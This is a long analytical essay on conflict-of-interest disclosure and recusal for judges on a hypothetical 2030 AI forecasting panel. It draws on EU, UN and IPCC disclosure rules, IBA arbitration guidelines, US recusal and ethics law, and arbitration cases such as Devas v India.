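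The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) includes the disclosure form. Applicants list jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts from the past five years, along with seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies. They also list research support that they or their institution received in the same period. They declare current shareholdings that exceed €10,000 in one company or carry at least 5% of its votes. They also answer questions about intellectual property, expert testimony, positions in which they "defended an opinion" in the field, and the interests of a spouse, parents or children.

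If an applicant answers Yes on the form, Commission staff decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or restrict what the applicant may discuss, draft or vote on as a member. The declarations are public, although the Commission asks search engines not to show them. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page has a single file with every member's biography and declaration.

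The United Nations has a much shorter rule for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members write an annual assessment of the technology. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when nominated and "on an ongoing basis" if appointed. It doesn't provide for publishing these disclosures or specify when a member should withdraw. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) says the resolution is vague because governments could not agree on more detailed principles.

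The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel presents these disclosures as a way to keep the panel's advice impartial. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objected that the panel's first report contained no declarations from individual members. That report named three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders but gave no amounts or conditions. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

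Tucker and colleagues added that missing declarations are not evidence of capture. Their own article ends by disclosing that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that the website that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures take up only a few lines, so the UN panel could hardly argue that doing the same for 40 people would be too much work.

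Both panels include Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of AI risks. The EU routinely publishes his declaration of interests. A reader of the UN panel's first report, which Bengio co-chaired, would have had to know to look for it among the EU's publications.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a useful comparison because it has a detailed disclosure form but keeps the answers confidential. Under its conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC, 2024), authors complete the form before they start and report any changes every year. Working-group officials review these forms and can refer hard cases to a standing committee.

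| Body | What members declare | Who sees it | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Work, advisory roles and research support over five years; current shares above a threshold; patents, public positions, family | The public | On any change |
| UN scientific panel | All financial, professional and personal conflicts | Not specified in the resolution | Ongoing |
| IPCC | Current work, funding, investments, patents and other significant roles | Officials and a review committee | Yearly, and on any change |

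The IPCC's form covers only current interests, so a judge who left a lab last month would not have to disclose that job. But it is more precise than the EU's form about future jobs. It counts a pending application for a particular job as an interest, but not the mere possibility of applying one day. Neither form has a question about bets. C would disclose the $10,000 wager only in answer to the open question at the end of each form, and only if C thought it relevant.

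### A form for the 2030 panel

The form below is based on the EU's, with the additions an AI forecasting panel would need. For each entry, the judge also states whether a Yes, a No or neither would favor the interest. Without that, an outsider can't tell whether two judges' ties offset or reinforce each other.

| Item | What the judge declares | Made public | Secretariat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers and clients | All paid work and advisory posts in the past five years | Names and dates | Pay |
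| Shares and options | Holdings in any AI company, vested and unvested | Company and a value range | Exact holding, option prices, vesting dates |
| Broad funds | Whether the judge holds any, and whether any specialises in technology | Yes or no | Fund names and values |
| Grants | Funding to the judge or the judge's research group, including pending applications | Funder, range and end date | Application details |
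| Compute credits | Free or discounted computing and early access to models | Provider and range | Terms on which the provider can withdraw them |
| Family | Jobs and holdings of a partner, parents or children | The company concerned | Names, relationship and amounts |
| Job talks | Applications, offers and negotiations | Nothing until they end | Company and stage |
| Bets | Any position on this question or one closely tied to it | Side and stake | Account details |
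| Recorded forecasts | Probabilities given on this question or a similar one | Forecast and date | Anonymous accounts |
| Confidentiality agreements | Other party, subjects covered, penalties | Existence and other party | The text, if the other party allows it |
| Anything else | Whatever a forecaster who lost might wish to have known | A short description | Details |

Options and unvested shares need separate entries because their present value can be misleading. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose a lab's shares are worth $50 and an employee has an option to buy one at $40, a gain of $10 if used now. If the share price rises by 1%, to $50.50, the gain rises by 5%, to $10.50. An option holder may therefore care more about a small change in the lab's fortunes than someone who owns shares with the same present value. Unvested shares are shares the employee has yet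 to earn, usually by staying in the job, so they also give the holder a reason not to upset the employer.

Disclosure forms should list compute credits separately because academics may not think of them as money. A research group that relies on a lab's free computing, or on early access to its models, could lose months of work if the lab withdrew either. A cash grant that the university has already received is harder to take back.

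To assess a ruling, the public mainly needs to know that a judge has a tie, roughly how large it is and which answer it favours; exact sums add little. There is still a case for publishing everything, since Tucker and colleagues favour individual, itemised declarations for the UN panel, and 60 experts have accepted them in the EU. But the EU form doesn't ask about job talks, and a judge could lose their current job if those were published. Full publication would also reveal the interests of relatives, who didn't volunteer for the role, though the EU does require members to warn relatives first.

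The private column of the disclosure form is safe only if the secretariat acts on what judges enter there. Forecasters can't object to a job negotiation they don't know about, so the secretariat has to decide for them whether the judge may sit. Once the talks end, it should publish the entry and its decision. Its own staff should fill in the same form, since they choose what evidence the judges read.

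Judges would complete the form before appointment, confirm it every year, and report changes within, say, two weeks. They would also confirm it just before seeing the evidence and again before voting, when an undisclosed tie could do the most harm. These two checks would take a few minutes for a judge with nothing new to report.

### The form filled in for B and D

Suppose Professor B's lab grant is worth $400,000 over three years. It ends in June 2031, a few months after the panel votes, and B has already applied to renew it. D's confidentiality agreement is with a different lab and covers that lab's unreleased systems and the terms on which D left.

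| Item | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| Employers and clients | University | Lab until 2028, self-employed since |
| Shares and options | None | Agreement forbids an answer |
| Broad funds | Yes, none specialising in technology | None |
| Grants | $400,000 from a lab, renewal pending | None |
| Compute credits | $50,000 a year from the same lab | None |
| Family | None | None |
| Job talks | None | None |
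| Bets and recorded forecasts | None | None |
| Confidentiality agreements | Lab may read papers 30 days before publication | With the former lab |
| Ruling that would benefit the interest | Probably Yes | Cannot say |

B's $300,000 in index funds creates little conflict of interest, so a single Yes on the form is enough to disclose it. If one AI company made up 7% of the funds, B would indirectly own $21,000 of its shares, which is more than the EU's €10,000 threshold for a direct holding. But a ruling that moved the company's share price by 1% would make B only $210 richer or poorer. The IPCC lets its authors leave out broadly diversified funds over which they have no control, and this arithmetic supports that choice.

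B should disclose the renewal application because it will be pending in 2031, when B decides whether the lab's products can replace engineers. If B only hoped to apply someday, the IPCC's approach to jobs would suggest leaving it out. The entry "Probably Yes" is B's guess at which answer the lab would prefer. The lab might prefer a No, for instance if it feared that a Yes would bring stricter regulation, and B should say so if there is reason to think so.

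D's form omits the most important information, so the public can't tell whether D still owns shares worth more than A's or owns none at all. The secretariat shouldn't accept D's private assurance that there is nothing to worry about, because D would then be the only judge of D's own conflict. It could ask the former lab to consent to the disclosure of three narrow facts: whether D holds shares or options, whether D could lose them by criticising the lab, and whether the agreement restricts what D may write in published reasons. This follows Lady Arden's suggestion that a disclosure can be useful without being complete.

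If the lab agrees, D completes the form and the organiser treats D like any other candidate. If it refuses, the IBA rule applies and D should decline the seat. This may seem unfair to D, who could be the most impartial of the five. A lab could also withhold consent to keep a knowledgeable critic off the panel, so the organiser should publish the refusal. An English court can sometimes infer consent from an arbitration agreement, but a lab that never signed up to the panel has made no agreement from which to infer it.

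### When disclosure backfires

If forecasters know about a judge's tie, they can presumably allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested a similar assumption by having students estimate how much money was in jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for being accurate. Other students, who had examined the jars close up, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator's figure was high, and the researchers told only some estimators about this incentive.

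| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers suggested figures about $4 higher when their conflict was disclosed, but estimators who knew of the conflict marked the advice down by only about $3 more, from $3 to $6. These estimators earned less than those whose advisers had the same conflict and kept it hidden.

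The researchers suggested two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers may be compensating because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, ran six experiments in which an adviser stood to gain if people chose the worse of two options. People who heard the adviser disclose this trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing the advice after such a disclosure hints that the adviser is corrupt, and many people would rather take a bad deal than do that to someone's face.

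How much of this applies to a panel is debatable. A judge votes Yes or No, so they can't exaggerate to allow for discounting, as someone could by raising an estimate from $20 to $24. Disclosure could still reduce guilt, since a judge who has declared $2 million in shares may feel entitled to vote as they please. Discounting works even less well for votes than for coin estimates, because estimators could choose their own figure, while a forecaster who distrusts A's vote has to accept the panel's resolution.

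The discussion before the vote is the closest match, because judges advise one another there. A could argue harder for Yes after declaring the shares, reasoning that everyone has been warned. The other six might then hesitate to call A's argument weak because it would sound like an accusation.

### Conditions under which disclosure helps

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that the pressure to comply fell when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when the adviser didn't know that the listener had been told, when people could change their minds later, and when they decided in private. An organiser can arrange most of this easily. The secretariat, rather than A, would circulate the judges' declarations, and the judges would vote by secret ballot at least a day after the discussion, so that nobody has to contradict A in person. If the declarations are public, it is impractical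 for the organiser to keep A unaware that colleagues know.

Disclosure can also work before anyone gives advice. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Judges can respond this way only to ties they can drop. A may be unable to sell unlisted shares without the lab's permission, but C might close out the bet on learning that the form is public, and B could withdraw the renewal application. An organiser should therefore send out the form as early as possible, preferably when the question opens.

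Professional norms seem to matter too. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias in advice when advisers had a strong norm of putting the client first. A panel might get some of this benefit by having judges sign a commitment to decide on the evidence alone when they sign the disclosure form. But the coin-jar result is a reason not to rely on this commitment when a judge has a large stake.

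Declarations are probably most dependable as a way to decide who should take part. EU staff can read a member's form and keep the member out of a vote without estimating how far the member's shares have shifted their opinion. Tucker and colleagues ask for the same at the UN, through a standing conflict-of-interest committee and rules on recusal, because "disclosure alone is insufficient". The coin-jar estimators, by contrast, couldn't replace a conflicted adviser.

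Declarations also make later research possible, such as the studies of votes on US drug advisory committees. The IPCC destroys its forms five years after the end of the assessment the person contributed to. A forecasting organisation may need a decade to collect enough rulings for a similar study, so it should keep its forms for longer and tell judges so before they sign.

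## When employment or shares should exclude a judge

Once a judge has declared a connection, the organiser must decide whether the judge may rule. International arbitrators, US federal judges and US government officials work under quite different rules about jobs and shares. A single share in a company that is party to a case disqualifies a federal judge, while an official may own up to $15,000 worth and still work on a matter involving the company.

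### The reasonable-observer test

Under the IBA's reasonable-observer test, an arbitrator must step aside if an informed outsider would have justified doubts about their impartiality, even without proof of actual bias.

In A's case, the observer would know that A's employer sells AI, that a Yes would help advertise it, and that A's salary and savings depend on that employer. The observer could think A honest and still doubt A's impartiality, since the forensic experts in the experiment by Murrie and colleagues didn't notice their own bias.

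The IBA requires arbitrators who doubt their own impartiality to withdraw, regardless of what an outsider would think. It does not relax the test late in a case. If A had joined the lab a week before the vote, the inconvenience of losing a judge so late would not be a reason to let A stay.

The test's weak point is that the organiser has to imagine the observer. An organiser who works among AI researchers, for whom shares are an ordinary part of pay, may imagine an observer who also considers shares ordinary. The IBA limits the organiser's discretion by listing typical situations, graded by seriousness.

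### The IBA's lists applied to AI

| List | Effect | Examples involving jobs and shares |
|---|---|---|
| Non-waivable red | The arbitrator can't sit, even if everyone agrees | Employee or director of a party; significant financial interest in a party or in the outcome |
| Waivable red | The arbitrator can sit only if all parties know of the conflict and expressly agree | Shares in a privately held party; employer with a significant commercial relationship with a party |
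| Orange | The arbitrator must disclose the tie, and can sit if nobody objects within 30 days | Material holding in a listed party; former employee of a party |
| Green | The arbitrator need not disclose the tie | Insignificant holding in a listed party |

An objection to an orange-list tie doesn't remove the arbitrator automatically. Whoever decides the objection applies the reasonable-observer test.

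The lists refer to parties, and a forecasting question has none. But the IBA allows anyone with a "direct economic interest" in the result to be treated as a party. When a question opens, an organiser could likewise name the companies it will treat as parties. For a question about one model, that would be its developer. For the 2030 software question, it could be every lab whose systems are in the evidence. A lab's gain from a Yes might be too indirect to count in an arbitration, but including the labs is the more cautious choice.

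A is then an employee of a party and can't serve as a judge, even if A sells the shares or every forecaster consents.

D's past job at the lab is on the orange list. Some orange-list ties, such as having been a party's lawyer, no longer count after three years, but the item on former employees has no time limit. D should therefore disclose the job and could probably sit. If D still owns unlisted shares in the lab, that tie is on the waivable red list, or on the non-waivable red list if the holding is significant. D's eligibility could therefore depend on the answer missing from D's disclosure form.

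The lists cover shares held "directly or indirectly", which could include B's index funds. Many index funds own Microsoft, which owns a large stake in the privately held OpenAI. Read literally, the waivable red list would apply to almost everyone with a pension. The IBA recommends applying its guidelines with "robust common sense", which would put B's funds on the green list.

B's grant is harder to classify because no item covers research grants. The closest item is an employer's significant commercial relationship with a party. A $400,000 grant is small for a university, but it may pay for much of B's own research, and the lab will be considering B's renewal application when the panel votes. An informed observer would probably worry about that, so the grant seems to belong with the ties that need express consent.

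Express consent is practical when two companies are in dispute, but when a question has thousands of forecasters, a single refusal or unanswered email would keep a judge out. For most forecasting panels, the waivable red list therefore works as a list of exclusions, at least while judges without such ties are available. Parties to arbitrations often write the IBA's guidelines into their agreements, according to Cooley's *International Bar Association Publishes 2024 Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest*. An organiser could similarly put its own list into a question's terms, so forecasters know before they take part which ties will exclude a judge.

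### Anthropic's move to the stock market

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the company sold shares at $83 and that they opened at $111.50.

The listing moved small shareholders to a less restrictive IBA list. On 18 November, an arbitrator with $5,000 of shares in Anthropic would have needed the express consent of all parties to sit in a case against the company. A day later, the arbitrator's interest in the company's success had hardly changed, but the same holding probably counted as an insignificant amount of listed shares, which the arbitrator need not disclose.

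There are still reasons to treat private shares more strictly. Their owners are often staff or early investors with other ties to the company, outsiders can't look up what the shares are worth, and a judge who wants to sell them may be unable to. A stock market listing doesn't immediately remove the difficulty of selling. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Many more were to become available in stages over the following year. A former employee required to sell all their shares before joining a panel might have had to wait.

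A large holding can exclude a judge even after a listing, because the IBA puts a "significant" financial interest in a party on its non-waivable red list, though it doesn't define "significant". Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the average Anthropic employee's wealth after the listing at more than $40 million. A's $2 million would look modest beside that, but an outside observer would compare it with what most people earn or save and surely call it significant.

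OpenAI is still unlisted but expects to be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Its shareholders may therefore move from holding unlisted shares to holding listed ones while the 2030 question is open. The organiser should check each holding's category again just before the ruling.

### The rule for US federal judges

Under section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, federal judges must step aside if they know that they, their spouse or a minor child living with them has a financial interest in a party, "however small". This applies whether or not the case could affect the value of that interest, and the parties can't waive the rule. Judges should also keep track of their own investments and make a reasonable effort to learn about those of their spouse and minor children.

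Federal law on disqualifying judges was looser until Congress rewrote it in 1974. According to *Recusal*, a guide to the case law, the 1948 version disqualified judges who had a "substantial interest" in a case, which left room to argue about what was substantial.

The modern rule exempts shares that a judge owns through a mutual fund, unless the judge helps to manage the fund. B's index funds would therefore be acceptable whether they were worth $300,000 or $3 million. The exemption doesn't require the fund to be diversified, so on its face it would also cover a fund that invested only in AI companies. A judge with a large sum in such a fund might still have to withdraw under a more general part of the statute, which applies whenever a judge's impartiality "might reasonably be questioned".

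The absolute rule also covers only parties to the case. Shares in a party's competitor disqualify a judge only if the outcome could substantially affect the shares, or if the general test applies.

A judge who discovers a small holding after putting substantial time into a case can sell it and continue, provided that the outcome could not have substantially affected the holding. This rule is more practical than the IBA's, under which the stage of the case is irrelevant, and it would suit a forecasting panel whose judges inherit a few shares or marry someone who owns some.

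### Dollar thresholds for US officials

US officials may not take part in a matter that will have a "direct and predictable effect" on their own financial interests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) exempts holdings that are too small or too remote to matter. For matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract or an application to sell a drug, the limits are:

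| Combined holdings of the official, spouse and minor children | Limit |
|---|---|
| Listed shares in the parties | $15,000 |
| Listed shares in all affected companies, including those that aren't parties | $25,000 |
| Funds that concentrate on the affected industry | $50,000 |
| Diversified funds | None |

The exemptions for shares apply only to listed companies. An official who holds even one unlisted share in an AI lab would need an individual waiver.

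The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000. The new limit is an administrative choice and isn't based on evidence that holdings sway people only above that amount.

These rules also apply to outside researchers who sit on federal advisory committees, and one of the regulation's examples resembles B's case. A university researcher is on a committee reviewing a company's heart device. The same company pays the university to help develop a kidney dialysis machine. The researcher may take part in the review, because nothing suggests that the committee's opinion of the heart device will affect the dialysis contract. If the committee were reviewing the dialysis machine, the effect on the university would be direct, because the committee's comments could oblige it to do more testing.

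By this reasoning, B could sit if the lab's decision on the grant didn't depend on the panel's ruling. But B can't be sure of that, and the hope of pleasing a funder could influence B even if the funder never noticed. Under the regulation, officials who pass the financial test should also consider whether a reasonable person would still question their impartiality.

The regulation is stricter about job negotiations. If an official is negotiating for a job with a company, the company's financial interests count as the official's own. The same rule on a forecasting panel would exclude a professor who owned no shares in a lab but was discussing a job there.

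### Bright lines and thresholds

A bright-line rule, such as the "however small" rule, is easy to apply because the organiser needs to know only whether a judge owns the shares. Judges can't stay on a case by persuading themselves that their holding is immaterial. The rule also causes little disruption when judges can sell their shares or someone else can take the case.

A threshold requires the organiser to keep checking the value of judges' shares, because prices move. Suppose a judge bought $12,000 of Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83. At the opening price they would have been worth about $16,100, which is over the officials' limit for shares in a party. By Friday's close, at $88.30 according to MarketWatch, they would have been worth about $12,800. The judge would have become ineligible and then eligible again within two days. The regulation suggests a standing order with a broker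 to sell whatever exceeds the limit.

The argument for a threshold is that a ban on owning any shares excludes people for trivial reasons. Someone with $200 of Alphabet shares in an old account would have to leave a panel judging a Google model, even though the ruling could hardly raise the value of those shares by a dollar. Such exclusions matter more for AI panels than for courts, because fewer people are qualified to serve and many of them own technology shares. A strict rule about shares can also distract from larger ties that it doesn't cover, such as B's grant.

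Some US agencies ban certain holdings outright, in addition to applying the general thresholds. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited financial interests*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, forbids certain employees to own shares in commercial banks. Even a $2,000 holding is forbidden, although it falls below the general $15,000 exemption limit. According to a notice from the Office of Government Ethics, the Securities and Exchange Commission similarly barred its staff in 2024 from owning certain funds that specialise in one sector.

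These agencies deal with the same companies every day, so one holding could create a conflict repeatedly. A standing council that rules on AI questions every quarter is in a similar position. It could reasonably forbid its members to own individual shares in AI companies and give them time to sell.

A threshold seems enough for a panel that will make one ruling. The 2030 panel could exclude employees of the labs whose systems it will assess, along with anyone who holds those labs' unlisted shares or options. Other judges could keep up to $15,000 of listed shares in AI companies, and diversified funds would not count toward this limit. The organiser should announce these rules when the question opens, so that judges with larger holdings have years to sell.

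### What a ruling is worth to a judge

All these limits apply to the size of a holding, but the judge's incentive depends on how much the ruling would change its value:

stake = value of the holding × percentage gap between its price after a Yes and its price after a No

If A's lab would be worth 1% more after a Yes than after a No, A's stake is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000. Suppose 10% of B's index funds is in companies that the ruling affects. B's exposure is then $30,000, and the same 1% difference makes B's stake $300.

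The 1% is only an assumption, and the answer changes in proportion to it:

| Price gap between Yes and No | A's shares | B's funds | $15,000 of listed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $200 | $3 | $1.50 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $30 | $15 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $300 | $150 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $1,500 | $750 |

The officials' rule limits a $15,000 shareholding but exempts B's funds, even though the funds create twice the stake. This difference can be defended, because a broad fund owns both AI labs and companies that rent out programmers, and a ruling that helped the labs might hurt those companies. B's real stake is therefore probably smaller than the figure in the table.

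A judge's stake depends on the difference between the share price after a Yes and the share price after a No, which may be much larger than the price movement on the day of the ruling. Suppose the difference is 1% and investors already think a Yes is 90% likely. The current price then reflects most of the difference, so a Yes would raise the shares by about 0.1% and a No would lower them by about 0.9%. A would gain $2,000 from a Yes or lose $18,000 from a No, a stake of $20,000. An organiser who looked only at the rise after a Yes would put A's stake at $2,000.

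Few forecasting rulings are likely to make a difference of anywhere near 1% to a share price. At $88.30 a share, Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.2 trillion, so a 1% difference would require investors to value the company at roughly $12 billion more because seven people had voted Yes rather than No. By 2031 investors will have seen years of sales figures and news about whether employers still hire engineers, and the panel's opinion will add little. The shares also fell 21% between their first opening and the close on the following day without any ruling. New listings are unusually volatile, but a movement of 0.1% would be hard to detect in any technology share.

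The exceptions are rulings that trigger payments. The panel that was to verify OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI could have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, worth many billions of dollars, and the value of either company's shares might well have changed. A small unlisted start-up about to raise money could also gain from a favourable ruling, and no daily share price would reveal the gain.

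The calculation is often reassuring for a judge whose only tie is a modest shareholding. It doesn't justify seating A, even if the realistic price gap is 0.01% and A's shares create a stake of only $200, because it leaves out A's boss, colleagues and career at the lab. The arbitrators in Puig and Strezhnev's experiment favoured a fictional party that had merely appointed them, with no money at stake. A might also overestimate how far the ruling would move the share price, and so feel a stronger incentive than the formula implies.

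### Deciding question by question

The same judge can have opposite interests in different questions, or no interest in some. The table shows which answer would probably suit judges with various ties.

| Question | Employee of lab X | Employee of a rival lab | Owner of broad index funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has lab X's model passed a stated test? | Yes | No | Hardly affected |
| Which lab has the best model? | Lab X | The rival | Hardly affected |
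| Could AI do a software engineer's job? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Has AI beaten the official hurricane forecasts? | Neither, unless lab X makes weather models | Neither, unless the rival does | Hardly affected |

A rule that excluded only people with ties to "the lab being judged" would still allow the rival's employee in the first row to judge. The US regulation for officials covers interests in competitors. In one of its examples, a member of a committee reviewing a new lung cancer drug owns $20,000 of shares in the company that makes the only similar drug on the market. Approval would reduce that company's sales. The member may take part, but only because the holding is below the $25,000 limit for affected companies.

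The organiser of a ranking would do better to exclude employees of all the leading labs than to seat one from each and let their loyalties cancel out. If each votes for their own employer, their votes add no information, and the judges without ties decide the result. Labs without an employee on the panel would also be at a disadvantage.

Replacing one lab's employee with another's wouldn't remove the conflict on an industry-wide milestone, because all the labs may want a Yes. US officials have to distinguish rules aimed at an identifiable group from policies that affect nearly everyone. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies can disqualify an official who owns shares in one, while a safety rule for all employers doesn't. For someone with shares in a lab, the 2030 question is closer to the meat-packing case, since only a few labs could benefit directly. For B's index funds,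 it is closer to the rule for all employers, because any effect would reach them mainly through the wider economy.

If A's lab makes no weather models, A could therefore be a useful judge of the hurricane question, even though A should not sit on the software panel. An organiser with a pool of judges can check each judge's declaration against each question and choose that question's panel from the judges who are not excluded.

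Recusal should cover more than the vote. Under the officials' rules, giving advice or making a recommendation can count as taking part, so A should stay out of the panel's discussion and not comment on drafts of its reasons. If the panel wants information about A's lab, it can question A in writing as a witness and publish the answers.

The secretariat needs a similar rule. The IBA holds tribunal secretaries to the same duty of independence as arbitrators. The officials' rules add a sensible limit. In one example, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of shares in a company her agency is investigating. She may tell the investigators whether they can hire more staff, because that is peripheral to the case. On a forecasting panel, a staff member with lab shares could book the meeting rooms but shouldn't choose which test results the judges read.

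## When a public position or a bet should exclude a judge

C doesn't work for an AI lab and E doesn't own shares in one, but both have publicly committed to an answer and will have been wrong in public if the panel rules the other way. Arbitrators call this an issue conflict. It comes from a judge's earlier stated view on the point to be decided, and it can exist without a financial interest or a relationship.

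### Two arbitrators in Devas v India

In 2005 an Indian state company agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, an Indian multimedia firm. Investors in Devas later accused India of cancelling the deal in breach of a treaty. India planned to argue that it was protecting its "essential security interests", a phrase in the treaty. Two of the three arbitrators, Francisco Orrego Vicuña and Marc Lalonde, had already interpreted that phrase in cases against Argentina, and India sought to have both removed.

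Orrego Vicuña had chaired three tribunals that took the same view of the phrase, and Lalonde had sat on two of them. The tribunals held that a state could rely on its security interests only if it met the strict conditions for "necessity" in general international law. Committees that reviewed the three awards later criticised this reasoning and annulled each award in whole or in part. Orrego Vicuña defended the reasoning in a 2011 book chapter and wondered whether his critics were the ones who were wrong, while Lalonde took no further position.

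In *Decision on the Respondent's Challenge to the Hon. Marc Lalonde* (2013), Peter Tomka, then president of the International Court of Justice, removed the arbitrator Orrego Vicuña and kept Lalonde. He agreed with the investors that an earlier view is not enough to exclude an arbitrator. Exclusion also requires that the arbitrator appear to have prejudged an issue that is likely to matter in the case and on which the parties can reasonably expect an open mind.

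The awards themselves did not meet this test. The same arbitrators had, unsurprisingly, read the same clause the same way on similar facts, and they had signed all three awards before the first committee reported. The later chapter counted against Orrego Vicuña because it suggested that three critical reviews had not changed his view. Tomka asked whether a reasonable observer would think India had a chance of changing Orrego Vicuña's mind. Orrego Vicuña was entitled to his academic freedom, but India's right to an open-minded tribunal had to prevail. Tomka could accept Lalonde's statement that he "would certainly not feel bound" by the old awards, because Lalonde hadn't defended them since the reviews.

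India was right that the issue would come up. The tribunal's 2016 award dealt with essential security interests and whether India had to meet the standard of necessity, according to the published case report, *CC/Devas (Mauritius) Ltd v. Republic of India* (2021).

Each time arbitrators defend a view in public, changing their minds later becomes more embarrassing, and India argued that they may have a "professional interest" in not contradicting themselves. This is a reason to treat Orrego Vicuña differently from Lalonde, even though doing so could reward silence, since Lalonde may have been just as convinced and simply not have written a chapter.

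An organiser of an AI panel can use the same distinction. Suppose two candidates predicted in 2026 that AI would replace most programmers by 2028. In 2029, one says the prediction was wrong, while the other publishes an essay arguing that it essentially came true. They made the same forecast, but only the second has given people reason to doubt that evidence will change his or her mind.

### Academic writings in Urbaser v Argentina

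Three years earlier, a challenge to an arbitrator on the other side of the same legal argument had failed. Argentina had appointed Campbell McLachlan, a law professor who had agreed in a 2008 article with the criticism of the first of Orrego Vicuña's awards. In a textbook, he had also called another tribunal's decision "heretical" on a separate point that the investors needed to win. The investors argued that he could not rule for them without contradicting himself.

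Bucher and Martinez-Fraga (2010), the other two members of McLachlan's tribunal, rejected the challenge to him in *Decision On Claimants’ Proposal to Disqualify Professor Campbell McLachlan*. They held that an opinion on a relevant issue was not enough to disqualify an arbitrator without something else, such as a link to a party, an interest in the outcome, or a relationship with a witness or fellow arbitrator. They accepted McLachlan's assurance that his publications would not constrain him, and noted that academics should be able to change their minds. They also feared that under a stricter rule, no potential arbitrator would dare publish an opinion and the most experienced arbitrators would be the easiest to remove.

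IISD's *Arbitrator appointments in investment arbitration* criticised the decision and argued that parties should be able to challenge an arbitrator over views the arbitrator has expressed on points of law. Otherwise a party can choose an arbitrator because of a published view and the other side can do nothing about it, which creates a selection effect.

The two cases are closer than their results suggest. McLachlan had commented on the law as a scholar, while Orrego Vicuña had decided the point three times and then defended himself. The rules in *Urbaser* also required a "manifest lack" of the qualities an arbitrator needs, whereas those in *Devas* required only justifiable doubts. A forecasting panel has little reason to require a manifest lack of impartiality before excluding a judge, so *Devas* is the better model. But the warning about discouraging publication applies even more to forecasting,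 because platforms want experts to publish numerical forecasts. Excluding everyone with a published forecast would favour experts who kept theirs private.

### General opinions and advocacy on the case

The IBA guidelines divide positions according to how closely they concern the case. An arbitrator need not disclose a general legal opinion, such as one given in a law review article or lecture, even if the issue comes up in the arbitration. An arbitrator who has publicly advocated a position on the case itself must disclose it, and the 2024 version explicitly includes social media posts. An arbitrator who has given a party an expert opinion on the dispute can sit only if all parties expressly consent.

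By analogy, a judge on the 2030 panel wouldn't have to disclose an essay arguing that AI progress will be fast, but a post urging the panel to resolve the question as Yes would be advocacy on the case. Forecasts are harder to classify, because a forecaster who gave Yes a 70% chance in 2027 could not have been commenting on evidence from 2031.

A stance on the criteria can be a more serious prejudgment than a forecast. Suppose a candidate for the panel has never given a probability but has written several times that no test, however realistic, can show that AI could do an engineer's job until companies dismiss their engineers. That candidate has already answered one of the main questions the panel must decide, and an organiser who asks only about forecasts would not find this out.

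### Rehnquist's case for judges with opinions

In *Laird v. Tatum*, the plaintiffs challenged the US Army's surveillance of civilian political activity. Before he joined the Supreme Court, William Rehnquist had testified to a Senate subcommittee for the Justice Department. He mentioned the case twice and gave a view of the law that contradicted the plaintiffs' claims. The Court later ruled against them by five votes to four, with Rehnquist in the majority. They then asked him to disqualify himself.

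In *Laird v. Tatum*, Rehnquist (1972) refused to recuse himself and, unusually for a Justice, published his reasons. He argued that most Justices reach the Court in middle age, and that by then any competent lawyer has opinions about the Constitution. A mind that was a blank slate "would be evidence of lack of qualification, not lack of bias". Whether the public knows a judge's opinions is largely a matter of chance, since a government official has to testify and a private lawyer may never have to. Precedent also supported him. Felix Frankfurter had helped draft a law on labour disputes while he was a professor, and later wrote the Court's opinion in a leading case on its meaning.

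Much of this applies to AI. By 2031, anyone who has been paying attention will probably have an opinion on whether AI can do software engineering, so a panel of people with no known views would still include people who have views.

But the argument doesn't address the plaintiffs' main complaint. They objected to his having spoken against their own claims while representing one side, not to his having a general philosophy. His list of precedents shows that Justices had often sat in such cases, but not that their earlier positions had no effect. He also decided the motion himself, while conceding that "fair minded judges might disagree" about it.

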